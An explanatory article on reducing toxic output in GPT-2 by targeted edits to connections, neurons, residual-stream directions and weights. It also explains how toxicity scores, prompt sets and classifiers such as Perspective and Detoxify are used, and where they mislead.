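# Reducing toxic text in GPT-2 by targeted intervention: methods, results and measurement

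## GPT-2, toxic text and targeted interventions

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It continues a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some openings, including inoffensive ones, lead it to produce insults, slurs or profanity. Researchers have used GPT-2 to test whether they can reduce such output by changing a small part of the network, or the signals inside it, instead of retraining the whole network. They usually measure the problem with a toxicity score, which is an automatic classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude, insulting or hateful.

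OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives their sizes as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The original GPT-2 paper gave slightly lower counts for the same models, so "117M" and "124M" both refer to GPT-2 Small.

| Version | Parameters | Layers | Vector width | Release in 2019 |
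|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | February |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | May |
| Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | August |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | November |

OpenAI staggered the releases because of concerns about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), when it held back the larger versions. It released the largest version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Most work on toxicity uses the Small or Medium version.

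### What GPT-2 learned from

GPT-2's training text came from web pages linked on Reddit, a discussion site. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted pages that people had already filtered, so they collected every outbound link that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly over 8 million documents (40 GB of text), which they called WebText. Karma shows that some readers found a page interesting or funny, but not that the page is polite.

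Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran a toxicity classifier over WebText. It gave 4.3% of the documents, about 340,000, a score of 0.5 or higher. In OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText, the share was 2.1%. The higher share in WebText is a little surprising, because OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude sexually explicit and offensive subreddits (Reddit's topical forums). The two collections cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test the blocklist, but it clearly left a good deal of toxic text in. Among documents that appear in both collections, at least 63,000 came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined. The true number may be higher, because WebText doesn't record where each link appeared.

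The same paper has more direct evidence that the training text drives the output. Gehman and colleagues continued training one copy of GPT-2 Small on non-toxic documents and another on toxic ones, then had both copies and the original model write short passages without a prompt. The chance that at least one of 25 passages would score 0.5 or more for toxicity was 33% for the original model, 9% for the copy trained on non-toxic documents and 93% for the copy trained on toxic ones.

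Nothing in GPT-2's training countered what it learned from WebText. Microsoft's *gpt2*, a catalogue page for the smallest version, describes the model as trained only on raw text, with no human labelling. GPT-2 lacked the stage that developers of later chat models add, in which human judgements of good and bad answers shape the model. Model size appears to make little difference. OpenAI's advice to users, which the model-hosting site Hugging Face repeats, reports no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions on probes for gender, racial and religious bias, and Gehman and colleagues saw similar toxic behaviour in Small and Medium.

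### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text s₁, …, sₙ is the product of these conditional probabilities:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. To train the model, an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next in WebText become more probable. The quantity it lowers is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token:

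loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8 nats. On WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured perplexities from 29.4 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 18.3 for the largest.

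Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so an increase of 0.1 nats raises it by about 10%, whatever the starting point. It also depends on how the experimenter prepares the text. Radford and colleagues lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points by undoing formatting quirks in the test sets. A difference between 22 in one paper and 24 in another is therefore hard to interpret, but a rise from 22 to 24 within one set-up is a real decline in performance.

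### The parts that researchers intervene on

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It represents each token as a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small, and each layer in turn updates that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Layers only add to the stream, which makes it convenient for intervention. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a vector for each vocabulary token and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

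Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each head moves information between tokens by computing something from the stream at earlier positions and adding it to the stream at the current one. The heads in a layer operate independently, and their outputs add up. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP processes each token position separately, and most research on toxicity focuses on it.

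Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rewrote the MLP in a form that later studies adopted. Leaving out constant terms, its output for a stream vector x is

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Each i is one neuron. Its key vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate it, since the dot product kᵢ · x is large when the stream points in the key's direction. The function σ (GeLU in GPT-2) leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero, giving the neuron's activity, mᵢ. The neuron then adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by that activity, to the stream. Keys and values are weights, so they are fixed after training, while activities change with every token. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer and about 36,000 value vectors in total. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096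 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or about 98,000 value vectors.

The formula also links a neuron to particular words. Let t be the vector that the model uses to score some token at the output. Adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream multiplies that token's probability, before normalisation, by exp(mᵢ(t · vᵢ)). The term t · vᵢ does not depend on the input, so ranking the vocabulary by it shows which tokens a neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 randomly chosen value vectors from GPT-2 Small. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The annotators could attach 37% of the top tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. Most of the top tokens therefore fitted no concept that the annotators identified, though Geva and colleagues think the task was hard enough that annotators missed patterns.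 The ranking also covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers take the altered stream as their input and can amplify or cancel the effect.

### Four places to intervene

Given this anatomy, there are four things an experimenter can change.

The first is a connection between two components. Because the stream is a sum, the input to any head or MLP contains a separate term for each earlier component. The experimenter can replace one of these terms with zero, or with its average, for a single recipient, while all other components still receive the original signal. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) did this with a few of the 11,611 connections in GPT-2 Small.

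A direction in the residual stream is a less precise target. The experimenter finds a vector W that represents toxicity, chooses a strength α, and subtracts αW from the residual stream while the model generates text, so that x becomes x − αW. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this method on GPT-2 Medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

One can also change the activity mᵢ of selected neurons instead of editing the stream directly. This can mean turning down neurons that promote insults or turning up other neurons. Geva and colleagues took the second approach, reducing the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50% by increasing the contribution of just 10 value vectors.

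Finally, an experimenter can edit the weights directly, either by overwriting selected rows or columns of a matrix or by computing a change to all the weights in a single step. In task arithmetic, for instance, the experimenter trains a copy of the model on toxic text, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts it from the original weights.

These kinds of intervention overlap. Holding a neuron's activation at zero for every input has the same effect as setting its value vector to zero in the weights, and subtracting the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias vector in one layer. The interventions differ mainly in what they can target. Editing a value vector affects every later component that takes the residual stream as input, whereas cutting a connection affects only one of those components and doesn't correspond to changing any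 single weight.

### The contrast with fine-tuning

The usual way to change a model's behaviour is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train it on new examples or a new objective, usually with all weights free to change. In the toxicity literature, the usual comparison is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is −log σ(β log P − β log N), where P and N are the probabilities the model gives the preferred and rejected text, each divided by the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. Here σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the ratios affect the loss, which falls as P rises relative to N.

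Li and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a restricted edit to fine-tuning. The first is that fine-tuning can overfit. Suppose the objective is to keep the loss low on general training text while raising it on a small set of toxic examples. General web text also contains toxic passages, so the two goals conflict, and a network with 124 million free parameters can resolve the conflict by memorising the examples it should predict badly. It would then score well without losing the general toxic behaviour. An edit that can only remove connections lacks the capacity to memorise those examples. The second reason is that even light fine-tuning might reorganise the network's internal computation and so invalidate what researchers had already learned about it.

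The first argument seems stronger. On the second, Lee and colleagues later compared GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO and found that the weights had barely changed, with every parameter having a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. This is only one model and one training run, but it shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to change the weights much. Restriction also has a drawback, since a small edit that removes the behaviour may not exist.

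### What counts as removing a behaviour

Li and colleagues also gave the task a formal definition. They treat a behaviour as a distribution D of texts on which the model M has a loss below some threshold K; in other words, the model is good at predicting texts of that kind. Removing the behaviour means producing an edited model M* that satisfies two conditions:

- Efficacy: the loss of M* on D is above K.
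- Specificity: for every behaviour D′ completely disjoint from D, the loss of M* on D′ is no higher than that of M.

"Completely disjoint" means that no text has a positive probability under both distributions.

The efficacy condition alone is easy to satisfy. As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small only to predict toxic posts badly. The average toxicity score of its continuations fell from about 0.45 to 0.015 because the model produced gibberish. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 4.3 to 15.3 nats, considerably worse than guessing evenly across the vocabulary.

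No experiment can fully check this definition, because nobody can test every disjoint behaviour. Li and colleagues instead measured loss on held-out web text and on web text that followed a toxic passage, where they expected an edit to do the most accidental damage. High loss on a collection of toxic posts doesn't fully establish efficacy either, because it shows only that the model assigns those posts low probability, and the model could still write other toxic sentences. They therefore also scored the model's own continuations for toxicity, and most other studies of GPT-2 rely on such scores. As a result, "efficacy" has come to mean how much an intervention reduces the unwanted behaviour, and "specificity" how little it changes everything else.

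### Why GPT-2

A model without safety training suits such experiments because it produces toxic text that can be measured, and there is no earlier safety training to interact with the edit. An experimenter can also apply DPO to one copy of the model and a targeted edit to another, then compare the two.

Openness matters just as much, because none of the four interventions is possible without access to the weights or internal signals. Anyone can download GPT-2, and the smaller versions run on an ordinary computer. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) still recommends starting with small, open models because other researchers can then reproduce the work. The same reasoning applies here, since a reader today can load the same weights that a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small used, which isn't possible with a commercial model that its owner has updated or withdrawn.

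OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but not the full WebText collection it was trained on, so researchers checking whether an edit has made the model worse at predicting its training text generally test on OpenWebText instead. Gehman and colleagues estimate that the two collections overlap by only about 29% and that OpenWebText has half WebText's share of toxic documents.

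## How the toxicity of generated text is scored

To measure how toxic GPT-2's output is, researchers choose a set of prompts (openings for the model to continue), generate one or more continuations of each, score every continuation with a toxicity classifier, and combine the scores into one number. Their choices at each step differ, and the final number depends on all of them.

### The prompts

Most studies take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from OpenWebText. They split the documents into sentences, kept those of 64 to 1,024 characters, and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's Jigsaw team. Because toxic sentences are rare in web text, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on) rather than sampling at random. After removing text that wasn't in English,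 they cut each sentence in half by word count, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as the human author's continuation.

The released collection has 99,442 entries, according to TensorFlow's catalogue page *real toxicity prompts*, and the average prompt is about 12 tokens long. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or higher, but only 22% of the prompts do, because the toxic words usually fall in just one half of a sentence. More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore come from sentences that scored as toxic when whole, so these prompts aren't a sample of ordinary text.

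Gehman and colleagues also flagged a challenge subset of prompts for which each of their five unmodified models had produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9. The models were GPT-1, GPT-2 Small, GPT-3 and two settings of a model called CTRL. They counted 1,225 such prompts, but later studies give 1,199. Many of the prompts are themselves toxic. The innocuous ones tend to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

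The challenge subset is convenient because a few prompts yield a lot of toxic text. But it is an extreme 1.2% of the collection, and its prompts were chosen partly because GPT-2 Small continued them with toxic text. A score on this subset is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-2 would produce toxic text in ordinary use.

Some experimenters use other prompts. Li and colleagues took excerpts from posts on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, an anonymous forum, using only posts that Perspective had scored above 0.9. Their test measures how GPT-2 continues text that is already very toxic, whereas most prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are milder and test whether the continuation becomes toxic.

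### Generating the continuations

Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, by nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. This preserves most of the model's variety but excludes very unlikely tokens. The full collection requires about 2.5 million continuations. To save computation, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) used 5,000 randomly chosen prompts in *Whispering Experts*. They also generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, but sampled each token from the 50 most probable.

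Several later studies instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, did this with GPT-2 Medium on the challenge subset. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, did the same with GPT-2 Small, again with continuations of at most 20 tokens. Greedy decoding needs only 1,199 continuations for the whole subset, and repeating the run should give the same text.

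A greedy continuation shows only which token ranks first, not how probable the others are. In an example from Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium's most probable next token after a prompt ending in "she's full of" was a swear word. When they subtracted one vector from the residual stream, "it" moved into first place and the swear word dropped to fourth, so the greedy continuation began harmlessly. If the swear word still had a probability of 10%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one of 25 sampled continuations would begin with it would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

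Greedy decoding can make an intervention look more complete than it is, and it can also hide a real improvement. For example, if an edit lowers a swear word's probability from 60% to 40% and no other token becomes more likely than it, the greedy continuation still begins with that word.

### The classifiers

The toxicity model behind Perspective in 2020 was a convolutional neural network, an older design than the transformer. According to Gehman and colleagues, Jigsaw trained it on a private collection of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

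The network's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.97. This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To make their size meaningful too, Jigsaw calibrated them by isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve that maps the network's raw output to the observed share of toxic comments. If the calibration holds, about 70% of comments that score 0.7 are toxic.

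A Perspective score is therefore a probability, not a measure of severity. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a much larger language model, describes it as the probability that people would consider the text rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive them out of a conversation. A crude but trivial insult could score 0.95 and a veiled threat 0.5, because readers are more likely to disagree about whether the threat is toxic. The scores are also calibrated for comments like those Jigsaw used, which are rather different from a 20-token fragment generated by GPT-2.

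Detoxify is an open-source alternative to Perspective. Its developers fine-tuned BERT to classify toxicity. BERT is a transformer that processes a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Experimenters can download Detoxify and keep using the same version, unlike Perspective, which runs on Jigsaw's servers. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

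Suau and colleagues had already dropped Perspective for this kind of reason, since users could not fix the version of the model behind it. They compared seven public classifiers with it and chose one based on RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. They report an AUROC of 0.98 for this classifier and a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 with Perspective. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

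κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two classifiers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The other six candidates all had kappas of 0.47 or lower, including one of 0.01.

A kappa of 0.66 conventionally counts as substantial agreement, but Perspective labelled 55.7% of the texts toxic and the RoBERTa classifier only 41.2%. At those rates, pₑ is about 0.49, so a kappa of 0.66 implies that the two agreed on roughly 83% of the texts. Perspective alone must have labelled about 16% of the texts toxic, and the RoBERTa classifier alone between 1% and 2%. Switching from Perspective to the RoBERTa classifier therefore lowers a model's measured toxicity even without an intervention.

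Suau and colleagues also wanted a scorer whose training data did not overlap with the comments they used to choose which neurons to turn down. It isn't clear that the RoBERTa classifier meets this requirement, because they chose the neurons with comments from Jigsaw's 2018 public dataset and list Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 datasets as the classifier's training data.

### From scores to one number

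With 25 scores for each prompt, there are several ways to summarise them. Gehman and colleagues used two:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: find the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher.

Many later studies report the plain mean of all scores instead. The three can differ widely on the same output. Take an invented test with three prompts and, to keep it short, five continuations of each:

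| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Maximum | Any score of 0.5 or higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 0.40, 0.45, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | No |
| C | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Yes |

The mean score is 0.27, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.65, and the toxicity probability is 0.67, although only 2 of the 15 continuations reach 0.5. Prompt B has the highest mean but does not add to the toxicity probability, because none of its continuations reach 0.5.

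The summaries can also disagree about how well an intervention works. Suppose that one edit halves every score, while another reduces all scores to zero except the 0.90 and the 0.60, which it leaves alone:

| Summary | Original | Every score halved | Only the 0.90 and 0.60 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

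By the mean, the second edit is better. By toxicity probability, the first is a complete success and the second has achieved nothing.

The appropriate summary depends on the purpose. *GLaM* notes that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for many applications, and a mean score can easily hide such a rate. A 1% rate gives a 22% chance of at least one toxic result over 25 independent continuations, which makes the problem much easier to see than the mean does. The mean makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know whether an edit has shifted the model's output as a whole.

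For GPT-2 Small, Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. The toxicity probabilities were 0.88 and 0.48, so nearly half of the harmless-looking prompts drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. This doesn't mean that nearly half of the continuations were toxic. If each continuation has the same independent probability q of scoring 0.5 or higher, the probability of at least one in 25 is

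1 − (1 − q)²⁵

If all prompts within a group were alike, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would correspond to a q of about 2.6%, and 0.88 to about 8.1%. Real prompts vary, so the average q would be higher for the same toxicity probability.

The formula also shows that the same proportional reduction in q produces a smaller relative drop in toxicity probability when toxicity is high. If an intervention halved q in both groups, the toxicity probability would fall from 0.48 to 0.28 on non-toxic prompts, a drop of about two-fifths, and from 0.88 to 0.65 on toxic prompts, a drop of about a quarter. The intervention would look less effective on toxic prompts even though its proportional effect on individual continuations was the same.

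Both of Gehman and colleagues' summaries rise with the number of continuations, because each additional continuation is another chance of a high score. When GPT-2 Small wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 passages and 0.65 over 100. The mean does not rise in this way. For PPLM, a slow method that adjusts GPT-2's internal activity during generation, they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, compared with 25 for the other methods. That difference alone would tend to make PPLM look less toxic. With a single greedy continuation, the maximum and the mean are the same, so this problem does not arise, but the score gives no information about rarer outputs.

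Li and colleagues also report an average over only the prompts for which the original model's continuation scored above 0.9. The original model's average on this group is 0.944, and the selection guarantees that it is above 0.9. If the continuations were randomly sampled, some of these prompts qualified only because the model happened to produce an unusually toxic continuation, and a second run of the unedited model would score lower on them. Part of any drop on this group may therefore not be due to the edit. Averaging over all prompts avoids this problem.

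### Loss on toxic text

An experimenter can also test the model without generating text, by calculating its loss on toxic texts that people have written. If an intervention makes toxic language less probable, this loss should rise.

GPT-2 Small had a loss of 4.954 nats on Li and colleagues' held-out 4chan posts and 4.264 on OpenWebText. The difference of 0.69 nats means that the model gave tokens in the toxic posts about half the probability, on average, that it gave tokens in general web text. Li and colleagues also report a loss of 4.435 nats on only the toxic sequences where the original model's loss was below 5 nats. The model was already fairly good at predicting these sequences, so they fit Li and colleagues' definition of a behaviour most closely.

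Suau and colleagues used perplexity for the same purpose, measuring it on six categories of toxic comment from Jigsaw's dataset. Before any intervention, GPT-2 XL's perplexity ranged from 110.5 on threats to 207.3 on obscene comments, compared with 29.1 on Wikipedia. All six kinds of comment were therefore much harder for the model to predict than Wikipedia text.

This measure involves no random sampling, so the result is exact for a given set of texts. It also detects a change in a token's probability even when the token would rarely appear in a continuation. The test itself needs no classifier, but someone still has to decide which texts are toxic, and Li and colleagues used Perspective for that.

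The main weakness of the loss on toxic posts is that it averages over all tokens, and most tokens in a toxic post are ordinary words. In a 20-token post with one insult, an edit that makes the insult ten times less probable and changes nothing else raises the loss by only (ln 10)/20, or about 0.12 nats. The same edit could eliminate most of the insults in generated text. An edit that damages the model's grammar also raises the loss on toxic posts, without affecting toxicity as such, so this loss is meaningful only when compared with the loss on neutral text.

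The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. After Li and colleagues cut 84 connections in GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score of its continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.280, so by that measure the edit worked. But the model's loss on toxic posts also fell, from 4.954 to 4.895 nats, which means it became slightly better at predicting toxic text. One possible explanation is that the edit improved the model's predictions of ordinary words in those posts more than it lowered the probability of toxic words. Loss on OpenWebText also fell, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

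### Why baselines differ between papers

Given all these choices, unmodified GPT-2 has no single toxicity score. These are the starting values from five studies:

| Study | Version | Prompts | Classifier | Summary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Small | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | Perspective | Toxicity probability | 0.48 |
| Suau and colleagues | XL | RealToxicityPrompts, 5,000 at random | RoBERTa | Toxicity probability | 0.382 |
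| Lee and colleagues | Medium | Challenge subset | Perspective | Mean score | 0.453 |
| Yang and colleagues | Medium | Challenge subset | Detoxify | Mean score | 0.545 |
| Li and colleagues | Small | 4chan posts | Detoxify | Mean score | 0.453 |

Lee et al. and Li et al. both report a starting toxicity score of 0.453, but this is a coincidence. The two studies used different versions of GPT-2, different prompts and different classifiers, so the matching scores are not evidence that the models were equally toxic.

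Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-2 on the same 1,199 prompts but got toxicity scores of 0.453 and 0.545, respectively. Their other measurements of the unmodified model agree. Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 21.7 on WikiText-2, and Yang and colleagues give its natural logarithm, 3.08. The change of classifier is therefore the most likely cause of the gap, although a difference in decoding could have contributed.

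No fixed correction converts one scale into the other. The two studies' baseline scores for GPT-2 Medium were 0.09 apart, but their scores after DPO training were almost identical, at 0.208 and 0.210. The same fine-tuning method, with the same number of training pairs, therefore appears to reduce toxicity by 54% in one paper and 61% in the other. Each team trained its own copy of the model, so the classifiers may not account for the whole difference, but even percentage reductions can't be compared directly between papers.

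Suau and colleagues' baseline illustrates the same problem with a different summary measure. Weighting Gehman and colleagues' results by the numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts gives an overall toxicity probability of about 0.57 for GPT-2 Small. Suau and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 XL is much lower, at 0.382, although both studies drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from the same collection of prompts. This difference does not show that the larger model is less toxic, because the RoBERTa classifier labels fewer texts toxic than Perspective does and the sampling methods also differed.

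Toxicity scores from two papers that both used Perspective may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrains the classifier. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the output of all the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark of language models, with a newer version of Perspective, and the ranking of the models changed. A researcher who copies a baseline from an older paper and scores only the new method can mistake an update to the classifier for an effect of the intervention. It is safer to score the original and edited models together, using the same prompts, decoding settings and classifier version.

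## How far toxicity scores can be trusted

Scoring the original and edited models with the same classifier version gives a fair comparison only if the classifier errs equally often on both models' text. An intervention changes the text, so it can also change the error rate.

### Disagreement with human readers

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared Perspective scores with human ratings before and after detoxification. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-2 XL, and they tried three methods separately and together. First, they trained new copies of the model on web text after removing documents with high Perspective scores. Second, they generated up to four continuations and kept the one that a separate BERT classifier scored as least toxic. Third, they used PPLM to steer the model during generation. Using all three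 cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations from each setting. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. High scores had become rare, so the researchers included extra high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to compensate.

On average, human ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective scores, so the methods reduced toxicity and the classifier ranked them in about the right order. High scores were much less reliable after strong detoxification, when most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives. Perspective gave 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, and 0.90 to a description of a beer. The combination of all three methods left only three rated continuations in this range, so its false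 positive rate is very uncertain. However, the gap between human and automatic scores also widened with the weaker combinations.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw's documentation says that it normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. A score s is then the probability of toxicity only where toxic text is equally common. If toxic text makes up a share π of the output, and otherwise resembles the text in Jigsaw's dataset, Bayes' theorem gives

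P(toxic | s) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If the share of texts that are toxic, π, is 50%, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the text is toxic. If π is 10%, the chance is 50%, and if π is 1%, it is 8%. A successful intervention lowers π, which makes each remaining high score weaker evidence of toxicity. When scores are already low, a further drop may therefore bring no real improvement.

Li and colleagues' cuts and DPO training each left GPT-2's mean score above 0.2, well short of that range. False positives still inflate these scores, but a fall in false positives is unlikely to explain all of the large drops from the baseline.

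The usual 20-token limit adds further errors. Welbl and colleagues found that such short fragments often give too little context to judge toxicity, and that the cutoff can shorten a longer word to "ass", which triggers a high toxicity score. Perspective and the raters tended to agree more on longer continuations. These errors probably affect the original and edited models about equally, so they add noise more than they bias the comparison.

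### False alarms on identity terms and dialect

Some false positives are systematic. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe an early evaluation in which Jigsaw itself found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Words like "gay" often appear in abusive comments, and a classifier can learn to treat them as signs of abuse.

Detoxification can make toxicity scores less reliable. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from Welbl and colleagues' original model and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. After the strictest filtering of the training text, it appeared in 30.2% of those that scored above 0.5. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. An edit that only made GPT-2 avoid the word would lower its measured toxicity.

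Dialect causes a similar problem. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. Across all five, the classifiers tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than Standard American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced the bias to the human labels. Models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in.

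Perspective and Detoxify also show bias against African American English. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested both, along with several sentiment classifiers, on YouTube and Twitter posts and transcribed interviews, and found this bias in most of the methods. Welbl and colleagues report that Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English.

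When tweets were used as prompts, the original model's toxicity probability was 0.72 after tweets in African American English and 0.59 after the others. Human raters saw hardly any difference, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. Each group had only 100 continuations, so the raters could have missed a small real difference, but most of the gap in the automatic scores seems to come from the classifier. Detoxification can also make a model worse at predicting minority dialects, a separate problem that toxicity scores don't measure.

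### Harm without rude words

Classifiers also miss hostile text that contains no insults or profanity, such as a politely worded claim that some group is worth less than others. ToxiGen is a collection of 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, many of them hateful in this indirect way. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, ran samples from ToxiGen and three other datasets through five commercial moderation services in 2024. Perspective's error rates varied enormously:

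| Dataset | Type of hate speech | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, long | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC | Implicit, written by people | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, mostly machine-generated | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The choice of threshold explains some of the ToxiGen result. Perspective's AUROC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful statement higher than a harmless one, but most hateful statements fell below the cut-off. A mean score would reflect some of this difference, but a toxicity probability with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. Perspective's low false alarm rate on ToxiGen is also encouraging, because the harmless statements are about the same minority groups as the hateful ones.

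Blind spots this large make very good results hard to interpret. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) tested DExperts on GPT-2 Small. At every step, DExperts raises the probability of tokens favoured by a helper model trained on non-toxic text and lowers the probability of tokens favoured by a helper trained on toxic text. With DExperts, every continuation on RealToxicityPrompts scored below 0.5 for toxicity, while about 96% of the unmodified model's continuations did so on non-toxic prompts. On ToxiGen prompts, 98.5% of continuations with DExperts scored below 0.5, and Surana and colleagues describe the drop from 100% as a sign of brittleness.

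They measured both figures with Perspective, however. If a classifier flags a share a of toxic texts and a share b of harmless ones, and flags a share f of the whole output, then the true share of toxic texts is

p = (f − b) / (a − b)

Here f is 1.5%. With the ToxiGen error rates in the table, a is 24.6% and b is 1.2%, so p is about 1.3%. If b were zero, p would be about 6%. The error rates for GPT-2's continuations may differ from these, so the true amount of implicit hate speech could be almost zero or several times the measured amount.

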